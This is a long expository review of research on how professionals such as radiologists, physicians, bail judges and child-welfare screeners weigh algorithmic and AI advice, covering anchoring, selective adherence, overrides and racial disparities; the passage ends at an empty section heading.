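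The AI gave every finding a confidence score and marked it with a red triangle if the score was at least 60%. This threshold provides a test of anchoring, because a finding scored at 59% is almost as likely to be present as one scored at 61%, and a rational reader should treat them almost alike. Among radiologists who saw the AI first, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the threshold. Among those who committed to an answer first, it jumped by 11 points. Since the commit-first group rarely changed an answer, most of its jump probably reflects differences between the findings. The 13-point gap between the groups is a better estimate of the effect of seeing the triangle early than the full 24 points.

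Seeing the AI's output first made a difference mostly for findings that were not critical to the animal's health. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 76% of the time if they saw the AI's output first and 65% if they committed to their own reading first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists looked more carefully when a mistake would matter more.

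Seeing the AI's answer first made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 91%, compared with 90% for the commit-first group and 94% for the AI alone. On the findings where experts are most likely to agree about the truth, radiologists who saw the AI's answer first were right more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%). If these figures are accurate, showing the AI's answer first is better as long as the AI is wrong on fewer than a third of such findings. That threshold is very rough because the differences are small for a study of 19 people.

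Physicians also did about equally well whether they could use a language model from the start or only after answering alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 physicians diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The group that answered alone first then pasted the case and their answers into the model, which gave its own assessment and compared it with theirs.

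The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The AI-second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's output. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). The model alone averaged 87%, so moving towards its answers should usually have helped.

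The experiment also found anchoring in the opposite direction, with the physician's answers influencing the model. Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering those answers, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In a sample of cases where the model received the physician's answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it received only the case. The AI-second group therefore got a less independent second opinion than the researchers intended. A hospital could fix this by withholding the physician's answers until the model has finished its own analysis.

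Other physicians have done better when they made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. Those who received advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who received it with the case, and then those with no advice. The first group processed the clinical information more thoroughly and was better at telling correct advice from incorrect. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found a similar benefit among people who score sleep recordings. Using the AI as a final check reduced undercounting by about 24 percentage points compared with using it from the start, though many scorers still preferred to have it from the start.

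### The cost of committing first

People who commit to an answer may defend it. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's changed only 5% of the answers that disagreed with it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They rated the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. In *The Devil's Advocate*, an experiment with 30 specialists who diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, committing first helped in cases of medium difficulty but could reduce accuracy in difficult ones. The paper's explanation is that being contradicted after committing to an answer threatens an expert's professional identity.

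This resistance isn't inevitable. In Everett and colleagues' AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after the physicians saw the AI's assessment, and fell in 12. These physicians may have been more receptive because they read a written comparison of their reasoning with the model's, while the radiologists saw a confidence score and perhaps a red triangle. This is a guess, since the tasks and professions also differed.

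Whether the protection does more good than harm depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose a person's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs. If the AI's standard deviation is 5, the best weight of 0.8 reduces the typical error to about 4.5 points, but a stubborn person who gives it only 0.3 ends up at about 7.2. If the AI's standard deviation is 20, a person who gives it a weight of 0.5 has a typical error of about 11.2 points, which is worse than if they had ignored it. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* found a similar pattern in teams. Early advice improved their predictions because they adopted it more readily, but it made their predictions worse when the algorithm was poor. Early advice also led teams to put less effort into solving the problem together, which might matter later if the algorithm fails.

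I think people have the most reason to commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's estimate when the adviser is unproven or when they have information it lacks. Committing first also leaves a record of what the person would have decided alone, which an institution needs to tell whether the advice is helping.

Another option is to collect a human judgement and an AI judgement independently, without asking the person to revise, and have a second human break the tie if the two disagree. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found this more accurate than giving the AI's answer to a person as advice in every dataset they examined. They attribute the difference to people's limited ability to tell right advice from wrong. The method takes a second person's time whenever the first disagrees with the AI.

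## Selective adherence: following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence is following advice more readily when it fits one's prior belief or a stereotype about the person in the case. It differs from automation bias, which is accepting too much wrong advice, because someone who adheres selectively may give advice a sensible weight on average but still give it more weight in some people's cases than in others.

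Suppose an official rates the severity of cases on a ten-point scale, averaging 6 for one group and 5 for another, and an adviser rates both groups at 4. If the official gives the advice a weight of 0.5 for everyone, the ratings become 5 and 4.5, and the gap falls from 1 point to 0.5. Suppose instead that the official thinks of the first group as troublesome, so gives this reassuring advice a weight of only 0.2 for that group but 0.8 for the second. The ratings become 5.6 and 4.2, and the gap grows to 1.4. The adviser treated the groups identically and the average weight is still 0.5, so neither an audit of the adviser nor a measure of overall reliance would reveal the problem.

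Selective adherence doesn't always widen a gap. The advice here is 2 points below the official's rating of the first group and 1 point below the rating of the second, so the gap grows only if the second group's weight is more than twice the first's. With weights of 0.3 and 0.5, the advice would still reduce bias, shrinking the gap to 0.9, but a weight of 0.4 for both groups would shrink it to 0.6.

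### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three survey experiments. Participants evaluated teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

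In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no evidence of automation bias, but this comparison tests only whether people defer more to algorithms than to experts. The result would have been the same if participants had accepted wrong advice from both despite the contrary evidence.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, again found no more deference to the algorithm than to a human expert. This time the researchers also varied whether the advice fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group, and participants were more likely to follow it when it did. This effect was about the same for algorithmic and human advice, so replacing the algorithm with an expert would probably not have reduced it.

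More agreement with advice does not always mean the advice had more influence. Suppose that, without advice, participants would reject a minority teacher 40% of the time and an equally good majority teacher 30% of the time. If a prediction of poor performance raises both rates by 20 percentage points, participants will agree with it 60% of the time for the minority teacher and 50% of the time for the majority teacher. They are prejudiced, but the advice influenced them equally in both cases. To identify selective adherence, researchers also need to know what people would have decided without the advice.

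In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities relying on an algorithm wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias.

That is plausible, but both the date and the kind of participant changed between the second and third experiments. Civil servants may be more even-handed than the public because of their training, regardless of the scandal. They may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered carefully, while treating real applicants differently. Or the effect in the second experiment may have been a fluke.

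Repeating the experiment with the general public after the scandal would help explain why the civil servants did not adhere selectively. If the public still adhered selectively, the civil servants' training or caution would be the more likely explanation. If the public no longer did, testing civil servants in a country without such a scandal could help distinguish greater awareness from a chance result.

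*Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, by Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, describes a replication in which some participants are randomly assigned to "pre-decisional accountability", where they know before deciding that they may have to justify their choice. A scandal presumably makes officials expect to justify their decisions too, so a reduction in selective adherence under accountability would support the awareness explanation. If selective adherence did not appear even among participants without the accountability treatment, the result of the second experiment would look weaker.

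### Advice that confirms a professional's judgement

People may also follow advice selectively because they trust what confirms their existing views, whether or not a stereotype is involved. *‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, studied this with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each crime chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI recommended one of the places. The researchers knew from earlier interviews with police which place officers would find more sensible. For example, officers expected the robbers to escape by car along the highway.

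Officers trusted the AI 0.38 points more on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62) when it recommended the place that fitted police intuition. Explaining the recommendation had no significant effect on trust. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, so a difference of 0.38 points would correspond to odds only about 10% higher.

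Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers are prone to confirmation bias and that automation bias is less of a risk. The claim about confirmation bias has better support, because the experiment did not test whether officers would accept clearly wrong advice. The researchers also excluded from their analysis a group that had received no recommendation, so the results don't show how many of the officers who "followed" the AI would have gone to the same place anyway.

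*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found a similar pattern among psychologists, who trusted and accepted AI triage recommendations more when these matched expert judgement.

Trusting advice more when it agrees with you is partly rational. Suppose an officer picks the better of two places 70% of the time, the AI does so 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the AI is right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, it is right about 63% of the time. A rational officer would trust the AI much less when they disagree, but would still follow it.

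The same habit can widen a gap between groups even if an official applies it to everyone. In the example at the start of this section, the advice was 2 points from the official's rating of the first group and 1 point from the rating of the second. An official who always gives a weight of 0.8 to advice 1 point away and 0.2 to advice 2 points away would reach the same ratings of 5.6 and 4.2. The stereotype needs to affect only the official's first ratings, because a general distrust of surprising advice then limits how much the advice corrects them.

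### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky judges make their first bail decisions by phone. A pretrial officer calls with details of the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decides within a few minutes. In early 2011 the officer also had a risk score from 0 to 24, based on 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but did not give the number.

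In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The law asked for a big change. About 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges had been granting "lenient bail", meaning release without a money requirement, in only 32% of cases. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. (These rates are higher than the rate of lenient bail because some defendants pay money bail and go home.)

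Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Defendants who score 13 and 14 have almost the same predicted risk, but after the reform only a score of 13 came with a recommendation of lenient bail. Assuming nothing else changes at this cut-off, the recommendation made lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more likely. But the risk label also changes there from moderate to high, and defendants just above the cut-off are more likely to have a previous felony conviction.

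Both of those differences existed before the reform, when the jump at the cut-off was 6.5 points. Subtracting that from the new jump leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants who scored 14 received lenient bail, this is a relative increase of about 40%.

Officers did not have to mention the risk level before the reform, so Albright also adjusts for the possibility that some judges started hearing it at the same time as the recommendation. The adjustment uses the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remainder puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40% for these marginal cases.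 The estimates are fairly noisy because fewer than three months of pre-reform data were usable.

### Why a recommendation might change a judge's mind

Albright thinks the recommendation worked by lowering judges' liability for mistakes. Because of the selective labels problem, only a judge's lenient mistakes are visible. This gives judges a reason to be too strict, but a recommendation to be lenient lets them share the blame. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that some of the blame may go to the legislature instead.

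A simplified version of Albright's model shows how this changes decisions. Suppose jailing a defendant brings the judge 1 unit of criticism, and half of the defendants who get money bail stay in jail because they can't pay. The expected criticism from setting money bail is then 0.5 units. If a crime by a released defendant brings 4 units, the judge will require money from anyone whose risk is above 0.5/4, or 12.5%. If the recommendation halves the criticism for such a crime to 2 units, the threshold rises to 25%. A defendant with a 20% risk now gets lenient bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

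Among people accused of misdemeanours who had none of the risk factors on the checklist, the share given lenient bail rose about 15 percentage points from 66%. Judges could already tell that these defendants were low-risk, so this increase is the best evidence that judges were not simply learning about risk.

This does not prove that liability was the reason, because Albright did not measure blame. Judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's policy, or they may have wanted to avoid the small effort of explaining an override. Kentucky's judges are elected, so one could test whether the recommendation has more effect when a judge is about to face an election. The liability explanation predicts that it would, while the other two give no obvious reason to expect this.

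### The racial difference

Albright (2024), in an earlier draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, also compared Black and white defendants. Before the reform, judges gave the two groups lenient bail at almost the same rate, 30% and 31%. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The increase was larger for white defendants even among people with identical scores.

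Individual judges in Kentucky seem to have followed risk scores selectively. The Intercept (2020) reported a 2019 finding that judges there overrode moderate scores to set cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Megan Stevenson, a researcher who had also studied Kentucky's reform, told the outlet that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants but as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

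However, Albright found that most of the difference was between judges. When the analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the reform, the racial difference of 8 points shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants in their caseloads followed the recommendation less for everyone. Their response was about 4 points smaller for every 10 percentage points added to that share.

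In a hypothetical example of how this creates a racial gap, a rural judge has 950 white and 50 Black defendants, and a city judge has 600 white and 400 Black defendants. The recommendation raises the rate of lenient bail by 20 percentage points in the rural court and 5 points in the city court, for both races. Across the two courts together, the rate rises by 14.2 points for white defendants and 6.7 points for Black defendants.

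Albright suggests that the recommendation gives judges less political cover in racially mixed places. In the liability example, if blame falls only from 4 units to 3, the threshold rises to just 16.7%, and the defendant with a 20% risk still has to pay. But the link between a judge's caseload and response was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether the county was rural, so city judges may respond less for reasons unrelated to race.

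The Kentucky case is therefore good evidence that neutral advice can widen a racial gap, but weak evidence that individual judges follow that advice selectively. Warning judges about stereotypes would do little to close the gap if the main problem is that some courts ignore the recommendation for everybody.

### Prejudice or private information

A judge who overrides advice more often for one group may be acting on information that the advice didn't take into account. For example, two defendants with the same score can differ in how violent the alleged offence was. If such details were worse on average in one group's cases, an unprejudiced judge would override lenient advice more often for that group. Albright's data cover the charges and the defendant's record but not what the officer and judge said on the phone. Recordings of these calls would let researchers compare cases in which judges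 had heard similar details.

Judges also had phone calls before the reform, yet they treated Black and white defendants nearly equally. That is some evidence against this explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Before the reform, judges were presumably giving lenient bail to the easiest cases in both groups. They were then asked to extend it to harder cases, where the private information might differ more between the groups.

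Outcomes could also help show whether judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard. If they do, the riskiest Black defendants given lenient bail should get into trouble less often than the riskiest white defendants given lenient bail. Researchers would have to find these borderline cases, perhaps by comparing strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases. Comparing everyone given lenient bail would not work, because one group may contain more people who are obviously safe.

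Vignette experiments avoid the problem because they vary only the person's group. Participants may still imagine missing details based on a name, but those details come from the stereotype rather than private information.

A more direct test would vary the direction of the advice. Suppose an official rates a case at 5, and a researcher then randomly shows advice of either 3 or 7. The first rating already reflects what the official knows about the case, so an official with unusually good information about one group should give advice about that group less weight in both directions. A stereotype that fits higher ratings would instead make the official give more weight to the 7 than to the 3. A general distrust of surprising advice would not produce this difference either, because both pieces of advice are 2 points from the first rating.

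The Kentucky reform can't provide this test, because the law recommended only leniency. Courts also couldn't fairly give judges random advice in live hearings, but judges could rate closed cases with the names changed.

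## Overruling and disregarding advice in courts, child protection and admissions

A judge who departs from a risk score may be acting on a stereotype or on information that the score leaves out. Institutions that let people override AI advice are relying on the second possibility. Their argument has three premises: people have relevant information that the model lacks, they use it to decide when to override, and their overrides are right more often than the advice they replace.

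People who overrule an algorithm usually do have information that it lacks. A pretrial score may include a defendant's past arrests but not the fact that his sister has offered to drive him to court. This extra information can also mislead them, because some facts that seem important have no predictive value.

The second premise holds in some settings. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, describe a randomized trial of student advising at Georgia State University, where roughly two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm lacked. But people also override for reasons that have nothing to do with the case. One is algorithm aversion, which means giving an algorithm less weight after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still outperforms the available human. A judge might distrust a score for months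 after a "low-risk" defendant commits a robbery, although a low risk was never a promise. (Some experiments have found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which laypeople give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.)

Evidence on the third premise is mixed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites several earlier studies. In these, hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires overall, and many physicians who departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, did no better than chance. But physicians and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because experts know when a guideline doesn't fit.

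### Comparing a judge with an algorithm

The third premise is especially hard to test in court because nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. An algorithm that released the same number would choose the 80 with the lowest scores. The judge released 70 of those 80, of whom 12 misbehaved, and jailed the other 10. Court records can't show whether the judge did better than the algorithm, because they don't show how many of those 10 would have misbehaved if released. If two would have, the algorithm's misconduct rate would be 14 in 80, or 17.5%, which is lower than the judge's, but if eight would have, it would be 20 in 80, or 25%.

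Researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from those of similar defendants who were released, but the judge may have jailed the 10 for a good reason that isn't in the data. Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming the best or the worst about everyone in jail, but in Angelova and colleagues' data, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

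Quasi-random assignment of judges narrows this range. In the court that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges work in shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. As a result, the judges see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them.

In the example, suppose that judges who release 80% of the people the algorithm would release see misconduct by 16% of those released, while judges who release 90% see 17%. The rate rises because the more lenient judges also release people whom stricter judges considered too risky. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% covers everyone the algorithm would release, including the people a particular judge jailed, and gives the algorithm an estimated misconduct rate of 18%, compared with the judge's 20%.

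This extrapolation works only if the line continues in the same direction beyond the observed data. Judges in this court released 88% of the defendants for whom the algorithm recommended release, so the line usually doesn't have to extend far. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results from several methods of extrapolation.

They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, building on the bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues. A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm recommends, but agrees with it about who is riskiest, will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that release rate. The comparison therefore measures how well the judge ranks defendants by risk, not how cautious the judge is. It also captures both kinds of error. If a judge and an algorithm each jail 20 people from the same group and the judge releases more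 people who misbehave, the judge must also have jailed more people who would have behaved well.

### The 90% and the 10%

Angelova and colleagues' data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. The recommendation was to detain in about 16% of cases. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

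On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The 10% who outperformed the algorithm did so on both accuracy and fairness.

All of these judges saw the scores, so the study compares assisted decisions with decisions made by the AI alone. It can't show whether the weaker judges would have done worse without the advice.

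The better judges would be hard to identify from their records. They overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges did for defendants with similar scores and histories, and their demographics, politics and years of experience were similar. The only notable difference in their backgrounds was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better and weaker judges differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm did not. Judges in this city generally decide from a written report before the hearing, so Angelova and colleagues could examine most of what the judges knew. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that pretrial staff had noted, which predict more. They also set money bail more often, whereas the better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling.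 In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release. The better judges showed no such drop. The next defendants were no more dangerous than before, so these overrides clearly added noise.

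A court couldn't use these results to let only its best judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too noisy to identify who belongs to the 10%. Improving the algorithm may be easier. Pretrial staff already record the aggravating factors, so a future version of the score could include them, though someone would have to check that staff do so fairly.

Public scrutiny does not seem to make judges use the advice better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. This fits the suggestion from Kentucky that judges worry about blame, but it isn't clear evidence that they use the recommendations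 to protect themselves from it, because judges who wanted to look tough might have jailed more high-risk defendants without any recommendation.

### Why Dane County came out differently

The Dane County trial seems to contradict these results, because the commissioner there ordered less unnecessary cash bail than the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) or Llama 3 would have on their own. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that, for non-white defendants, the PSA alone had a significantly higher overall error rate than the unassisted commissioner.

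Seeing the PSA did not significantly improve the commissioner's accuracy overall, but Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which it might help. The best rule they found was to show it only when the scores were relatively high and the defendant had a flag for violence. This would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the results.

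| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | 62 judges | One commissioner |
| Unassisted decisions | None | About half of cases |
| How the algorithm decides alone | Releases as many people as the judge did | Follows its own recommendation |
| Main information | Written report | Documents and lawyers' arguments |
| Result | Algorithm alone beats most assisted judges | Commissioner orders less unnecessary bail than the algorithm alone |

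The number of decision-makers may be enough to explain the difference between the two results. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, by Raji and Liu, points out that only one commissioner took part in the Dane County study. If that commissioner was as skilled as the best 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city, both results could be correct. More cases would give a more precise estimate of this commissioner's performance, but they wouldn't show how a typical one performs.

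The comparisons also measure different things. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the commissioner's decisions, and a harsher rule produces more unnecessary cash bail even if it ranks defendants by risk equally well. The PSA might have done better if Ben-Michael and colleagues had adjusted its cut-off so that it recommended cash bail as often as the commissioner set it.

It might still have done badly, because the PSA seems to have been a weak predictor in this county. Griffin and colleagues found that defendants rated at high and low risk of missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. The mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, had developed its own tool and tested it on local defendants, and the scores predicted misconduct almost as well as more sophisticated algorithms did.

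The Dane County commissioner probably also had better information than the judges in the mid-Atlantic city. PBS Wisconsin reported, for example, that a public defender at the 2018 hearing argued against the district attorney's request for cash bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, the prosecutor is almost never present, the public defender adds little, and the judge has usually already decided.

Llama 3 is much weaker than the best language models of 2026, so its result may not apply to them. But a stronger model may not do much better if it receives only the PSA's inputs. In the mid-Atlantic city, a simple points system performed nearly as well as a more complex algorithm, which suggests that the information, not the method, limited performance.

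### Trials that change the judge

Randomizing advice case by case, as in Dane County, works only if seeing a score in one case does not affect decisions in others. Raji and Liu describe three ways this assumption could fail. Judges may rely on a score more when they see it more often, so showing it in half of cases could understate its influence after a full rollout. They may stop responding to the score if it flags too many people as high-risk. They may also lose trust in it after seeing its mistakes, which is known as algorithm aversion.

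Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the effect of first seeing advice from the effect of getting used to it:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{immediate effect} + \text{habituation effect}$$

The total effect compares someone who has always had the advice with someone who has never had it. If an adviser reduces a doctor's error rate by 6 percentage points at first, but the doctor gradually becomes careless and loses 4 of those points, the total effect is a reduction of 2 points. A short trial would end before most of that loss occurred.

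Exposure to advice can also change how people decide without it, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. Suppose an official errs in 30% of cases if they never see scores and in 24% if they always do. During a trial, the official learns from the scores, and the error rate in cases without scores falls to 26%. The trial would then show an improvement of 2 percentage points (from 26% to 24%), although the total effect is 6. If the official instead came to depend on the scores, and the error rate in cases without scores rose to 34%, the trial would show an improvement of 10 points.

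Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with changes like these. Imai and colleagues tested for influence between cases in Dane County and found none, but the test may have been too weak to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomizing decision-makers instead of cases, so that some always have the advice, some never have it, and others start or stop at different times. This design requires many decision-makers, so the Dane County trial, which had a single commissioner, could not have used it.

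This criticism applies less to Angelova and colleagues' study because the city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s, so most judges there had presumably settled on how to use them.

### Overrides that serve another aim

An override can go against the best prediction and still be reasonable. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, but sentencing judges have other aims, such as giving a punishment that fits the crime.

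Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's use of risk scores to help judges sentence people convicted of felonies. The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. However, the study found no detectable improvement in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

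Part of the explanation is that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend. The Washington Informer reports that this probably came from a long-standing practice of treating youth as a mitigating factor, not from an error in prediction. For example, a judge might know that a 20-year-old has a 40% chance of reoffending and a 45-year-old only 20%, but still give the younger defendant a lighter sentence because he seems less to blame. Counting that override as a mistake would treat a disagreement about values as a lack of skill.

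But age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so judges who are lenient rather than acting on it give up much of the score's potential to reduce crime. How much crime the score could have prevented is uncertain, because even a good score accounts for very little of the difference between people who reoffend and people who don't.

Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The judges may have become averse to the algorithm after seeing it fail, or decided that the scores added little to what they already knew. Either way, a study of only the first few months would have overestimated the scores' lasting influence.

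### Child protection in Allegheny County

The evidence for human discretion is more encouraging in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, call-screening workers decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records such as the family's previous contact with child welfare and the criminal justice system. The highest scores make investigation the default. Supervisors can override this default if they document their reasons, and they did so for 21% of the children it covered.

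In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of at least 15.

| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted workers, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
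| Tool alone | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The workers investigated about 2,400 fewer Black children and 400 more white children than the tool alone would have, counting a child once for each report. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with updated data from the county. The main result held, but some smaller ones changed, including the rise in investigations after the county began using the tool.

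Interviews suggest that some Allegheny workers helped narrow the gap by giving less weight to old records, much as the judges in Stevenson and Doleac's study gave less weight to a defendant's youth. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker as saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That worker checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs.

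A smaller gap does not prove that the workers' decisions were better. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted its targets, another report about the child or a foster care placement, more accurately than the workers did. The workers said they were considering other things. The tool's targets also depend partly on human decisions, so a family that neighbours or officials watch more closely may look riskier than it is.

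Because the county never intended the tool to decide alone, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions made with the tool to earlier ones made without it, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, the gap was 8.8 to 10.5 points. The tool reduced the overall investigation gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in the share of children removed from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

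So the disparity was smaller when workers used the tool than when they worked without it, and smaller than the tool would have produced alone. If workers had averaged their judgement with the tool's in every case, we would expect a gap between 11 and 20 points. The smaller gap suggests that they followed the tool more in some cases than in others. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the improvement was concentrated among high-risk reports, where investigation was often the default. Perhaps the default made workers treat high-risk families more alike, while they continued to override high scores based on old records.

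The gap in Allegheny County had not been shrinking before the county introduced the tool, but other things may have changed at the same time. A randomized trial elsewhere avoids this problem. *Better Together?* (2025), by Grimon and Mills, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that access also reduced the number of children hospitalized with injuries. However, they note that only 4% of the children in that setting were Black, so the result on race comes from a small group.

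### Overriding scores that were wrong

A technical fault in Allegheny County's tool allowed a more direct test of whether people can catch an algorithm's errors. During its first year and a half, the tool displayed incorrect scores for some reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

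This doesn't necessarily mean that workers recognised the errors, because someone who never looked at the score would show the same pattern. Suppose a worker ignores the score and investigates 80% of families who should have a high score and 30% of those who should have a low one. The worker will agree with a correct high score 80% of the time, but with an incorrect high score only 30% of the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that decisions changed when the county introduced the tool, so the workers probably gave it some weight while still relying on their own assessment.

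The county's procedure may have helped. Caseworkers gathered information and made their own recommendation before they ran the tool, much as in the commit-first experiments on anchoring. By contrast, Sele and Chugunova (2024), cited by Lee and colleagues, found that people monitoring an automated system were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, so an institution can't assume that people will override the worst advice just because they're allowed to.

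The protection may also weaken as staff change. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely to order an investigation, even in cases with the same score, so the difference doesn't prove that they used better judgement. But if their independence catches errors, an agency with high turnover could gradually lose that protection.

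### Two scores for the same college applicant

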